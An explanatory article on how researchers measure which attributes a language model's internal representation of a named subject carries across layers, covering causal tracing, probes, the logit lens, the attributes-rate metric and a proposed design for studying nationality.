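# Measuring which attributes a language model's representation of a subject carries, layer by layer

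## What a subject representation is and what it means for it to carry an attribute

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Given the words "Beats Music is owned by", a well-trained model continues with "Apple". Training stored this fact somewhere in the model's numerical weights, which often number in the billions, and the model has to recover it each time a prompt requires it. Researchers who study factual recall try to find where in the computation this happens, and much of their work has converged on the model's internal state at the end of the subject's name, here "Beats Music".

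They break a fact into three parts. The subject is the person, place or thing the prompt is about, here Beats Music. The relation is the kind of information requested about the subject, here its owner. The attribute is the answer, Apple.

### From prompt to prediction

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models on which researchers made many of the basic measurements, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and these vectors then pass through a stack of layers: 48 in the largest GPT-2, 28 in GPT-J. There is one vector per token position, and every layer revises every vector by adding to it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the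 update rule as

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the layer's attention sublayer, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer, a small feed-forward network. The formula leaves out normalization steps and bias terms.

The attention sublayer moves information between positions. It computes weights over position $i$ and the positions before it, and adds a correspondingly weighted mix of their contents. The MLP sublayer works on one position at a time:

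$$m_i^{\ell} = W_F^{\ell}\,\sigma\big(W_I^{\ell}(a_i^{\ell} + x_i^{\ell-1})\big)$$

The matrix $W_I$ compares the incoming vector with several thousand stored patterns, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ sets how strongly each match counts, and $W_F$ adds a stored vector for each match. Many researchers therefore treat MLP sublayers as a kind of memory, with the patterns as keys and the added vectors as values. GPT-J runs its two sublayers in parallel, so its MLP takes only $x_i^{\ell-1}$ as input. After the last layer $L$, a prediction head converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

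Applying the update rule over and over gives

$$x_i^{L} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}\big)$$

so the vector at any layer is a running total. That makes the measurements in this field possible. An experimenter can delete a single term of the sum and see what goes missing. An experimenter can also feed a half-finished total to the prediction head, which expects a finished one, and look at the tokens that come out on top. The result is only an approximation, and a worse one in early layers.

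In "Beats Music is owned by", if we treat each word as one token for simplicity, the vector at "Music" initially depends only on that token and its position. It would be the same in "Roxy Music". Attention then brings in "Beats" from the previous position, and an MLP sublayer can respond to the combination by adding information that neither word supplies alone. Geva and colleagues inspected the largest individual MLP contributions in GPT-2 and found one, at layer 20, that pointed towards the tokens Technologies, Apple, iPod, iOS and cloud.

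Geva and colleagues also used gradients to estimate how much each position's vector contributes, at each layer, to the score of "Apple". The position of "owned" mattered in the first few layers and then faded, apparently because the final position had absorbed its content, while the subject's positions mattered until deep in the network. In the upper layers, attention at "by" draws on the vector at "Music", and the prediction head then ranks "Apple" first.

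### Why the name's last token

Models of this type are autoregressive, so a mask prevents each position from attending to later ones. GPT-2's tokenizer splits the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", and only the position of "nea" can combine the whole name. Positions after the name can attend to it too, but their vectors must also represent the relation.

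The subject representation at a given layer is the vector at the last token of the subject's name. When the name opens the prompt, this vector can't depend on the relation that follows, because the attention mask blocks influence from later tokens. For example, the vector at "Music" is the same at every layer for "Beats Music is owned by" and "Beats Music was launched in". Since any question could follow, it helps if the model adds many facts about the subject at this point. In a prompt such as "The headquarter of WWE is in", most of the relation comes before the subject, so the subject representation may depend on it.

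There is direct evidence that the subject's last position matters most. Geva and colleagues blocked the prompt's final position in GPT-2 from attending to all but one of the subject's positions. The prediction usually stayed the same when the remaining position was the subject's last, but the probability of the answer typically fell by 50% to 100% when it was an earlier one.

Other work also shows the model combining a name's tokens at the last one. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) took the vector at the last token of a name, inserted it into a different prompt designed to elicit a description, and let the model continue the text. For "Alexander the Great", vectors from successive layers produced descriptions of Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only later Alexander the Great. The layers after the insertion can add information, so a correct description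 doesn't prove that the vector held all of it. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) found that in the early layers of Llama-2-7b, information about the individual tokens fades from the last position of names like "Eiffel Tower", and of ordinary words that the tokenizer splits, such as "northeastern". The paper's hypothesis is that the model is combining the pieces into a single vocabulary item.

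### The account of recall from 2022 and 2023

Interest in this position goes back to an experiment in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced causal tracing. The method runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model produces "Seattle", and the experimenters store every internal vector. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually spoils the answer. In the last run, they add the same noise but restore one vector, at one position and one layer, to its clean value. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector matters for the fact. Repeating the last run for every position and layer gives a map of which vectors matter.

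Across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points, nearly half. Restoring vectors near the end of the prompt in the last layers also had strong effects, as expected, since the prediction comes from there. The strong effect at the subject's last token was a new finding. When Meng and colleagues restored only a sublayer's output at that token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6. They proposed that MLP sublayers in the middle of the network retrieve stored properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

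Causal tracing locates vectors that are enough to help repair an answer. It doesn't show when information travels. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked attention from the final position to other positions, a few layers at a time, and arrived at an account in three steps:

1. In the early layers, mainly through the MLP sublayers, the subject representation gathers many pieces of information about the subject. This growth is called enrichment.
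2. Information about the relation passes to the final position.
3. The final position, now holding the relation, draws the matching attribute out of the subject representation through attention.

Enrichment is visible in the tokens that the prediction head scores highest. For "iPod Classic" in GPT-2, these include Edition, Ribbon, Series and Card at layer 25, and iPod, Bluetooth, Apple and iPhone at layer 35.

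The blocking experiments support the order of the other steps. Blocking the final position from attending to the relation's words in earlier layers lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%. Blocking it from attending to the subject had the most effect in the middle and upper layers, where it lowered the probability by up to 60%. For the last step, Geva and colleagues looked at what attention adds to the final position. In 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, at least one attention sublayer made an addition whose top-scoring token was the eventual answer. In those cases, the same token ranked only about 1,000th on average when they projected the subject representation onto the vocabulary. So attention picks the answer out of the many attributes that the subject representation carries. Close to a third of the queries had no such addition, however, and the sample contained only facts that the models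 got right.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has complicated this account. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that early attention contributes more than MLP sublayers in Qwen-based models. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) found single early neurons that control access to many well-known entities. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) found that a model can usually build the same attribute through more than one set of layers. The order of events has held up better. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that, in each, the relation began to control the final position 10 to 16 layers before the specific subject did.

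### Three meanings of "carries"

The claim that the representation of Joe Montana carries the attribute "football" can mean at least three things, and an experiment that supports one may not support the others. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) draw similar distinctions among the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation: a state may contain information, it may hold that information in a format that something downstream could use, and the system may actually use it.

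In the weakest sense, a subject representation carries an attribute if it yields words related to the subject. To find these words, one projects the representation onto the vocabulary with the model's own prediction head and takes the highest-scoring tokens. For Joe Montana, the top tokens at layer 22 of GPT-J include career, football, NFL and quarterback. The attributes rate measures how many of the top tokens belong to a list of words related to the subject. But related words can be a poor guide to specific attributes. GPT-2's top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, include Thailand and Bangkok as well as Indonesia and Jakarta, so the presence of Indonesia and Jakarta is not enough to show that the vector holds his country.

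In a stronger sense, a representation carries an attribute if a trained reader can recover the attribute from it. The reader may be a probe, which is a small classifier that learns to predict, say, a person's sport from the vector, or a map fitted to one relation. The claim means little unless the reader is limited. Joe Montana's name already settles which sport he played, so a reader large enough to memorize a table of athletes could get "football" from the bare token embeddings, before any layer has processed them. Baker and colleagues similarly note that the signals leaving the retina contain an object's identity, but not in a form that a simple linear readout could extract. For this reason, most researchers use only linear readers.

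Related words can appear even where a linear method fails to recover an attribute. GPT-J's tokens for Chromecast include device, HDMI, Google and Android. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested linear methods for reading the chief executive from GPT-J's representations of companies, and none matched the model's answer in more than 6% of cases. These are separate findings, the first about a product and the second about companies. GPT-J named the right executive for 69 companies, so a failed linear reading doesn't show that the model lacks the fact. The model may extract the name nonlinearly or over several layers.

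The reverse also happens. Hernandez and colleagues fitted one map for sport and another for university, and applied them to vectors from the prompt "Bill Bradley was a". Bradley was a US senator who had played basketball and studied at Princeton. The maps gave strong candidates for both attributes, while projecting the same vectors directly onto the vocabulary gave guesses at the next word.

In the strongest sense, a vector carries an attribute if the model's own answer depends on what the vector holds. Establishing this requires changing or removing the vector and checking whether the answer changes. Reading the attribute from the vector isn't enough, however accurate the method, because the model may not use what can be read. Hernandez and colleagues tested this with prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and had GPT-J complete the sentence a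 third time. Over 11,891 such prompts, the model ranked the true answer first in 2% of cases. Their map for the relation, applied to the vector at the last mention of the subject, ranked it first in 54% and among the top three in 71%. Without the false statements the model would have answered correctly, so whether it uses an attribute depends on the prompt as well as on the vector.

The same gap appears well outside factual recall. *Decodability is Not Causality*, a paper of 2026 on probes that detect whether a language model treats a statement as true, <br>

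reports that the internal features closest to a probe's weights need not be the ones that drive behaviour. A selection that also took account of how active each feature was, tested in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), flipped the model's behaviour nearly three times as often. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions. Probes read the count accurately from certain final-layer vectors that no longer affected the prediction, and they recovered little from middle-layer vectors whose replacement changed it.

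How much a model's answer depends on the subject representation varies with depth. Agarwal replaced the vector at the subject's token with one from a prompt about another subject. The model switched to the other subject's answer in 90% to 100% of cases when the replacement was in early and middle layers, but in only 2% to 4% when it was in late layers, because the final position had already received the information needed for the answer. Geva and colleagues projected the vector at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary in GPT-2 and GPT-J, and found that the share of related words kept rising through the layers. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that a subject representation can look richest in the vocabulary projection at a depth where the answer no longer depends on it.

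## Choosing the subjects, facts, prompts and token position

An experimenter first has to choose a set of subjects with known attributes, a way of presenting their names to the model, a token position to read, and a rule for scoring answers. A poor choice can produce a result that falsely suggests stored knowledge. Nationality shows most of the difficulties, because a name often suggests a country whether or not the model has stored any facts about the person.

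### Sources of facts

Many researchers use CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built to test methods of editing a model's facts. It pairs prompts such as "The official religion of Edwin of Northumbria is" with the correct completion. T-REx, another common source, aligns Wikipedia text with entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Researchers mostly use the subset of T-REx in LAMA, a 2019 benchmark. This subset covers 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each. Random samples from Wikidata include many obscure subjects. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) gives the examples of Umber Island and Brooklyn Island, two small islands near Antarctica that hardly appear outside encyclopedias.

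Curated sets give more control. Hernandez and colleagues assembled 47 relations, 26 of them factual, taking six of the factual ones from Wikidata and the rest from CounterFact. The relations range in size from 994 people with their mothers to 19 presidents with their birth years. *RAVEL* (2024) introduced a dataset with five types of entity in which every entity has a value for every attribute of its type. Its 3,552 cities all have a country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent. This makes it possible to compare attributes on the same entities. If the people in the birthplace set differ from those in the occupation set, a difference between the two results may come from the people rather than the attributes.

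A language model can also compile the list. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's model Claude for batches of up to 50 well-known entities and told it to skip any entity if it was unsure of even one attribute. This produced 4,610 entities, including 866 people. Because Claude's mistakes could end up as labels, they repeated the analysis on T-REx. There, linear probes at the best layer ranked the first token of the right answer top in 53% to 55% of cases, three to four times the rate from always guessing the most common answer. This was in the range of their earlier results, so labelling errors are unlikely to have produced the effect. The check does less to rule out a second problem, that a list of entities one language model is sure about will favour entities whose facts other models also recall well.

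### Keeping the facts that the model knows

If a model can't correctly complete a prompt about someone's birthplace, a failure to read the birthplace from its vectors is hard to interpret. Most researchers therefore keep only the facts that the model completes correctly. Geva and colleagues used 1,209 such queries for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. GPT-J correctly completed 4,652 (48%) of the 9,696 factual examples that Hernandez and colleagues collected, but the share varied a lot by relation. It gave the right continent for about 800 of 947 landmarks, but the right mother for only about 180 of 994 people.

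This filter restricts every later conclusion to known facts. A finding that nationality is readable at layer 15 applies only to people whose nationality the model can state. The vectors for everyone else might contain nothing about nationality, or might contain it in a form that the model fails to use. It's better to measure the failures as a separate group than to discard them.

The filter also selects a different set of facts for each model, so two models' scores may differ because one was tested on easier subjects. One remedy is to compare the models only on facts that pass the filter for both. Papers also differ in how strict the filter is. Geva and colleagues required the right token to rank first, while Ravfogel and colleagues accepted it anywhere in the top three in their T-REx test.

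A correct answer may still be a guess. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) asked models for the citizenship of invented people. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, answered Japan for Hirashima Hideyoshi, presumably because of the name. It answered Canada for Balo Windhair, and the prompt's wording favours that answer whoever the subject is.

Saynova and colleagues then examined the 1,209 CounterFact queries that GPT-2 XL answers correctly. They flagged 510 as possible products of such shortcuts: 335 through the wording of the prompt, 155 through the person's name and 20 through both. About 365 queries concerned subjects with fewer than 1,000 Wikipedia page views in 2019, and the model is unlikely to have memorized facts about them. Setting aside both groups left about 478 queries that may reflect real recall. Eight queries contained the word "not",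 including one that counts "French" as the correct ending of a sentence about the language Louis Bonaparte did *not* use.

These counts are rough. The test for name bias prompts the model with "[X] is a common name in the following country:" and flags the fact if the answer appears among the top ten tokens. Most people have names that are common in their own country, so the test will also flag many facts that the model has memorized. A flag therefore shows only that the model could have guessed the answer from the name. The test flagged the large majority of the 205 queries where it could apply, so a study of nationality that dropped every flagged person would have few people left.

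Mixing recalled facts with guesses and shortcuts does affect results, though. Saynova and colleagues ran causal tracing on separate sets. For facts that models probably recalled, they found the familiar result that MLP sublayers in the middle of the network were critical. For guesses and shortcuts, late MLP sublayers at the prompt's last token were critical instead. Their filter for real recall is strict: the right answer must appear in the top three for at least five rewordings of the prompt, the subject must have at least 1,000 page views, and none of the shortcut tests may apply. Across seven relations, only 191 facts passed for GPT-2 XL and 580 for Llama 2 7B.

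### Which token to read

The usual choice is the last token of the subject's name, which mattered most in the blocking test by Geva and colleagues. The alternative is to average the vectors over all the name's tokens. The average includes positions where the model has processed only part of the name, such as "Joe" without "Montana", so it mixes information about the person with associations from parts of the name. Ravfogel and colleagues tried both methods and found results of comparable size, although their paper is inconsistent about which one produced its main table. Averaging is therefore a reasonable check, but the last token is the better default for studying the subject representation itself. Longer subjects may need a different position. For newspaper headlines, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) reports better readings from a full stop added after the headline than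 from the headline's last token.

The first token of the prompt needs separate treatment. Geva and colleagues noticed that blocking attention to it usually lowers the probability of the answer substantially, whatever the token is. When they left the first position unblocked and blocked only the rest of the subject, the largest drop shrank from 60% to 40%. For the relation's words in GPT-J, a steady drop of about 20% across layers 5 to 20 shrank to less than 5%. The peaks for subject and relation stayed at different layers, so the order of events did not change, but part of the measured effect was unrelated to the fact. The simplest precaution is to start every prompt with the model's beginning-of-text marker, which keeps the subject's name out of the first position.

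### What to put around the name

An experimenter can feed the model a bare name, a neutral sentence containing it, or a question about it. The attention mask prevents text after the name from affecting the subject representation, so "Joe Montana was born in" gives the same vector as the bare name. "The nationality of Joe Montana is" may give a different one because it puts text before the name.

The order of subject and relation matters for CounterFact, because most of its prompts put the relation first. Hochman and colleagues compared the two orders and found no strong trend in how the attribute is computed, but their sample was small. Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention to the relation had a larger effect, over more layers, when the relation came first. They put this down to the first-token distortion, since a word from the relation usually comes first in those prompts.

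A preceding question can seem to have an effect that any change of wording would have. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), a study of what models hold about the spelling of words, <br>

first reported that putting a question about a word's last letter before the word made that letter easier to read from the word's own tokens, in all 16 models tested, by 0.062 on average. A follow-up in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) replaced the question with the words "In the word", which ask nothing. The question's remaining advantage for the last letter fell to 0.021 and appeared in only 11 of the 16 models, which is compatible with chance. Changing "The" to "In the" had moved the reading by 0.041. For word length, a clear advantage of 0.089 remained. So a preceding question can affect the subject's vectors, but an experimenter needs a neutral prefix for comparison before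 crediting the question.

Irrelevant text can also make linear readings worse. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* reports that adding ten random tokens before each name did so noticeably in Llama-2-70b, and that capitalizing the names did so to a lesser degree. A bare name after the beginning-of-text marker avoids both problems. Bare names also seem to work about as well as longer prompts. Hernandez and colleagues fitted their linear maps on prompts full of worked examples and got similar results when they applied the maps to vectors from bare names.

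### What counts as the right answer

Many answers are several tokens long. Geva and colleagues scored only the first token, so "Wash" counts as Washington. This works as long as no other answer starts with the same token. In Hernandez and colleagues' data, the 69 universities have only 37 different first tokens in GPT-J, because so many begin with "University of", and the 962 mothers have only 380. The 91 countries in their landmark relation all have different first tokens in GPT-J, but only 89 different ones in LLaMA-13B. A first token of "South" could mean South Korea or South Africa, so it's worth checking the list of answers against each model's tokenizer.

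Keeping only single-token answers removes the ambiguity but can exclude many answers. Wiland and colleagues calculated that the tokenizer of RoBERTa, an older language model, splits 88% of the names of 194 UN member states into multiple tokens. They instead write a full sentence for each candidate answer, add up the log-probabilities the model assigns to the sentence's tokens, and pick the sentence with the highest total. A probe trained to choose among numbered classes avoids the problem because it doesn't produce tokens.

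Some questions have several right answers. LAMA lists "Poland" as the answer for a country that borders Germany, so "Denmark" counts as an error. People with two citizenships pose the same problem. Nationality is also easy to confuse with attributes that usually go with it, such as country of birth and native language. Scores for related attributes can differ widely. In the T-REx test by Ravfogel and colleagues, probes on Llama-3.1-8B ranked the first token of the right answer highest for 86% of languages spoken, 57% of citizenships and 35% of places of birth. The gaps partly reflect how many possible answers each relation has and how common the most frequent answer is, but a study that uses one attribute as a stand-in for another may report the wrong number.

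Uneven classes inflate scores too. Antarctica is the right answer to 72% of LAMA's questions about continents because the list contains so many small islands. A reader that always answers "Antarctica" therefore scores 72%. For their own benchmark, Wiland and colleagues sampled each relation so that every answer occurs equally often. They also removed subjects whose names reveal the answer, as "Apple Watch" reveals its maker.

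### Keeping subjects apart

Anything trained on the vectors needs to be tested on subjects left out of its training set. Suppose a dataset contains five sentences about Joe Montana that all begin with his name. The five vectors at the end of the name are identical, so a random split of the sentences would put copies of the same vector in both the training and test sets. A probe could then score well by memorizing which vector goes with which country. Ravfogel and colleagues avoided this by splitting the subjects within each relation, 80% for training and 20% for testing.

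Spelling variants of one name belong on the same side of the train-test split, and so do relatives, who often share both a surname and a nationality. If the experimenter also uses scores to choose the best layer, those scores should come from a third group of subjects. The highest of 30 or 40 noisy scores is likely to be a little too high, so the experimenter should score the chosen layer again on subjects not used to choose it.

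### A design for the nationality of 1,000 people

To find out at which layers a model's subject representations carry nationality, a study could define nationality as country of citizenship in Wikidata and leave out people with more than one citizenship or with that of a state that no longer exists. It could aim for 50 people from each of 20 countries, so that always guessing the same country scores 5%. Some of the countries should share a language, such as Germany and Austria, or Mexico, Argentina and Spain, because otherwise a probe could score well using language alone. The study could also record each person's country of birth and native language to check for this later.

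Many candidates will fail the knowledge filter, so researchers should start with about 200 per country, or 4,000 in all. They should prefer people with Wikipedia pages in several languages, as Wiland and colleagues did, but record page views, since fame affects the readings. They should also drop names that contain the answer, such as Philip II of Spain.

The next step is to test what the model knows. The test uses eight sentences that begin with the name, such as "[X] is a citizen of", each completed with all 20 countries. A person counts as known if the right country gets one of the three highest totals in at least five of the eight sentences. Guessing would put the right country in the top three 15% of the time on a single sentence, so the test requires agreement across several. Running the same sentences with "He" or "She" in place of the name shows which countries the wording favours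 by itself. The study then needs a sample of 50 known people per country and a sample of the others for comparison. A small model may not know enough people, in which case using fewer countries is better than loosening the filter.

The name test is also worth applying, but to label people rather than exclude them. Ideally, the set includes at least ten people per country whose names don't point to it. If a probe can also read nationality for these people, the name is a less likely explanation, though a baseline probe trained on the name alone is still necessary.

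Give the model the beginning-of-text marker followed by the bare name, and save the vector at the name's last token after every layer. As a check, also save the average over all the name's tokens at each layer. Repeat the run with a short neutral phrase before the name. Many tokenizers treat a word differently after a space, so confirm that the name splits into the same tokens in both versions.

The final step is to divide the people into five groups of 200, with ten from each country in every group and relatives kept together. Each round uses three groups for training, a fourth for choosing the layer and the fifth for testing, and the groups rotate until each has been the test set once. If accuracy is near 60%, the sampling error is about 3 percentage points either way for all 1,000 people and 7 for a single test group of 200. For one country's 50 people it is about 14 points, so only large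 differences between countries would be meaningful.

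## Counting subject-related words in the vocabulary projection

The vector saved for each person at each layer has 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2 and 4,096 in GPT-J, none labeled with an attribute such as "football" or "American". The vocabulary projection is the easiest way to read the vector because it needs no training.

### The vocabulary projection

The projection applies the model's own prediction head to the vector from an intermediate layer $\ell$:

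$$p^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(E\,\mathrm{Norm}(x^{\ell})\big)$$

The matrix $E$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the normalized vector. In GPT-2, $E$ is also the matrix that turns input tokens into vectors, while GPT-J has a separate output matrix. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so an experimenter who only wants the top tokens can skip it. The final normalization step, Norm, can change the order because it multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, so a study should report whether it applied Norm.

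The method is also called the logit lens, a name that comes from a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes it as leaving out everything the later layers would add to $x^{\ell}$. It therefore estimates what the model would predict next if it stopped at layer $\ell$.

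The vector at "Montana" holds information that later positions may need, but it also helps predict the next token after the name, and the projection mixes the two. For Iron Man, Geva and colleagues' list of top tokens from layer 40 of GPT-2 starts with 3 and 2, probably because the film titles continue that way. Marvel, Ultron and Avenger come after them. For Mark Messier, a Canadian ice hockey player, Jr and Sr stay near the top alongside NHL and Hockey.

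### From a list of words to a percentage

Lists like these are suggestive, but comparing 48 layers and a thousand subjects requires a number. Human judges tend to disagree about how closely two words are related, especially when one is a noun and the other a verb. Geva and colleagues therefore automated the judgement. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Search the English Wikipedia for the subject's name and retrieve 100 paragraphs. They used BM25, a standard search formula that favours paragraphs where the words of the query, particularly the rare ones, occur often.
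2. Keep only the paragraphs that contain the exact name, either in the text or in the title of the page or section. Otherwise, a search for "2020 Summer Olympics" could bring in paragraphs about the 2004 Games. On average, 58.1 paragraphs per subject remained for the GPT-2 sample and 54.3 for the GPT-J sample.
3. Split the paragraphs into tokens with the model's own tokenizer. Remove duplicates, tokens of fewer than three characters, and stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "with". This left an average of 1,154 candidate tokens per subject for GPT-2 and 1,073 for GPT-J.
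4. Project the subject representation at a given layer and take the 50 tokens with the highest scores.
5. Count how many of the 50 are on the candidate list.

The attributes rate is the resulting share. If $T^{\ell}_s$ is the set of top tokens for subject $s$ at layer $\ell$, and $A_s$ is the subject's candidate list, then

$$\mathrm{rate}(s,\ell) = \frac{|T^{\ell}_s \cap A_s|}{|T^{\ell}_s|}$$

The experimenter builds the list once per subject and repeats the last two steps for every layer.

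To illustrate the calculation, we use ten tokens instead of 50. At layer 22 of GPT-J, the top tokens that Geva and colleagues list for Joe Montana are career, National, football, NFL, Award, retired, quarterback, throws and Field. The displayed lists omit stopwords, so we add "the" as a plausible tenth. Suppose Montana's candidate list contains all of these except "the", which step 3 removes, and "throws", because the paragraphs use only "threw" and "thrown". Eight of the ten tokens match, so the rate is 80%.

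Three of the eight matches (football, NFL and quarterback) identify his sport. None gives his nationality, since "National" presumably comes from "National Football League". A study of nationality could therefore find a very high attributes rate for a vector whose top tokens don't indicate nationality.

### How the rate changes with depth

In both GPT-2 and GPT-J, the average rate at the subject's last token rises through the layers to nearly 50% in the upper ones, or about 25 of the 50 tokens. Geva and colleagues also measured the rate at the subject's first token, at the token after the subject and at the end of the prompt. From the middle layers upwards, the rates at those positions were substantially lower. This supports reading from the subject's last token and shows that the high rate isn't a general property of vectors at that depth.

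Some of the related words might come from the name itself. To check this, Geva and colleagues projected the input embeddings, the vectors the lookup table supplies before any layer runs. They scored the mean of the name's token embeddings, and also scored each token's embedding separately and kept the highest rate for each subject.

| Source of the 50 tokens | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the vocabulary (calculated) | about 2.3% | about 2.1% |
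| Mean input embedding of the name | 4.1% | 11.5% |
| Best single input embedding in the name | 19.3% | 28.6% |
| Subject representation in upper layers | nearly 50% | nearly 50% |

The size of the increase depends heavily on the baseline. The rate grows about twelvefold in GPT-2 and fourfold in GPT-J relative to the mean embedding, but about 2.5-fold and 1.7-fold relative to the best single token. The mean is a weak baseline because an average of several unrelated embeddings may not resemble any token's row in the output matrix. The best single token's score may be slightly too high because it is the maximum of several scores, but it is still more informative than the mean for names such as "iPod Classic", where one token identifies much of the subject.

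The subject's own name can count as a match even when the model has no stored knowledge of the subject. Every paragraph that survives step 2 mentions the subject, so the name usually ends up on the candidate list. If the projection returns "Montana", that match adds two percentage points. Belrose and colleagues found this kind of repetition in BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other open models, where the logit lens often ranks the input token first in more than half the layers. Removing the name's tokens and their spelling variants from the list solves this problem.

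Individual attributes can also become less visible at later layers even as the average attributes rate rises smoothly. For Messier, the top tokens at layer 17 of GPT-J include Canadian, Canada and Toronto. At layer 22, none of these appears among the tokens that Geva and colleagues list, although NHL, hockey and ice do. For "iPod Classic", their lists for GPT-J include Apple at layers 13 and 22 but not at layer 17.

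### Chance, and a harder baseline

GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a list of 1,154 covers 2.3% of it, and 50 tokens drawn at random would contain about one match. Even the mean embedding in GPT-2 yields more matches than that.

This standard is easy to beat, though, because the calculation assumes that every token is equally likely to reach the top 50, while the candidate list consists mostly of words common in encyclopedia articles. A projection that favours such words would score well above 2% for any subject. There are signs of this in the published examples, where the lists for Montana and Messier at layer 22 of GPT-J both contain career, National and Award, although the two men played different sports.

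A stricter baseline scores Montana's top tokens against another subject's candidate list. If Messier's list contains career, National, Award and retired, four of the ten tokens in the worked example match it, a rate of 40%. If the list belongs to another American quarterback, it probably also contains football, NFL, quarterback and Field, which brings the rate back to 80%. The 80% score in this example therefore shows that the vector holds information about being a quarterback, but not that it holds anything specific to Montana. Words such as "Francisco" or "Notre" would be better evidence of that, since he played for San Francisco and studied at Notre Dame.

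In general, the experimenter can subtract the average rate over $n$ other subjects of the same type:

$$\mathrm{excess}(s,\ell) = \frac{|T^{\ell}_s \cap A_s|}{50} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s'}\frac{|T^{\ell}_s \cap A_{s'}|}{50}$$

The lists need to be the same length, because a longer list matches more tokens by chance. The choice of comparison subjects determines what the excess measures. If they are other quarterbacks, it measures information specific to Montana. If they are people with the same occupation from other countries, it comes closer to measuring nationality. The comparisons by Geva and colleagues vary the layer and the position but keep each subject's own list, so their curves don't separate facts about an individual from facts about the type. A rise from 20% to 50% could come largely from the model identifying the name as an athlete's.

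### What a match can mean

The attributes rate counts words related to the subject, whether or not they are true of the subject. Thailand and Bangkok, two of GPT-2's tokens for Sukarno, count as matches if the paragraphs about him mention them, as paragraphs about a president's foreign relations easily could. For Messier, GPT-2's top tokens include three teams he played for (Rangers, Canucks and Oilers) and two he didn't (Islanders and Leafs). Paragraphs about his career are likely to mention his opponents too, so the metric would probably count all five as matches.

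The metric also counts a word that occurs once in 58 paragraphs the same as one that occurs in most of them. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız, 2025) changes this for scientific topics by keeping only the 1,200 most frequent tokens for each topic, after removing stopwords and short tokens. It also removes stopwords and short tokens from the model's scores before taking the top tokens, which affects comparisons between papers. If "the" and "of" occupy ten of the 50 places, the highest possible rate is 80%, but after filtering it is 100%. Other studies have changed the matching itself. Choe and colleagues, for example, use an "objects rate" that also accepts tokens similar in meaning to a listed word. The list is also longer for subjects with more Wikipedia coverage, which makes it harder to compare famous and obscure subjects.

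Attributes that take several tokens cause a different problem. The projection scores one token at a time, so for "San Francisco" it can at best rank "San" and "Francisco" high separately. "Francisco" may not be visible at all at the end of "Joe Montana", because the text doesn't yet contain "San" to prompt it. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tracked predictions for facts with answers of one, two and three tokens. Once the first token of an answer was in the text, intermediate layers predicted the following ones correctly from a much earlier depth.

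Tokenizers also split words differently, which can affect comparisons between models. In the lists that Sharma and colleagues built for "reinforcement learning", the GPT-2 XL and OLMo-2 tokenizers keep "reinforcement" whole, but the Llama-2 tokenizer splits it, so its list includes "rein" and "cement". A Llama-2 vector that gave a high score to "cement", the building material, would count as a match for reinforcement learning. Dropping tokens of fewer than three characters doesn't remove these fragments. It's safer to keep only tokens that are complete words in the source text, though this loses some real attributes.

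The rate counts tokens separately even if they differ only in capitalization or spacing. GPT-2's vocabulary has separate entries for "hockey" and "Hockey", for example, and both are among Messier's top 50 tokens. A rate of 50% may therefore represent far fewer than 25 distinct attributes.

### Early layers and the tuned lens

The most serious doubt is that the curve could rise across layers even if the amount of information stayed the same. The prediction head was trained to read last-layer vectors. If earlier layers store the same information in a different format, the projection will miss it, so a low rate in those layers may not mean the information is absent.

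Geva and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely to explain the whole rise. They point out that the rate is low at the embedding layer and still increases over the last few layers, where the approximation is better.

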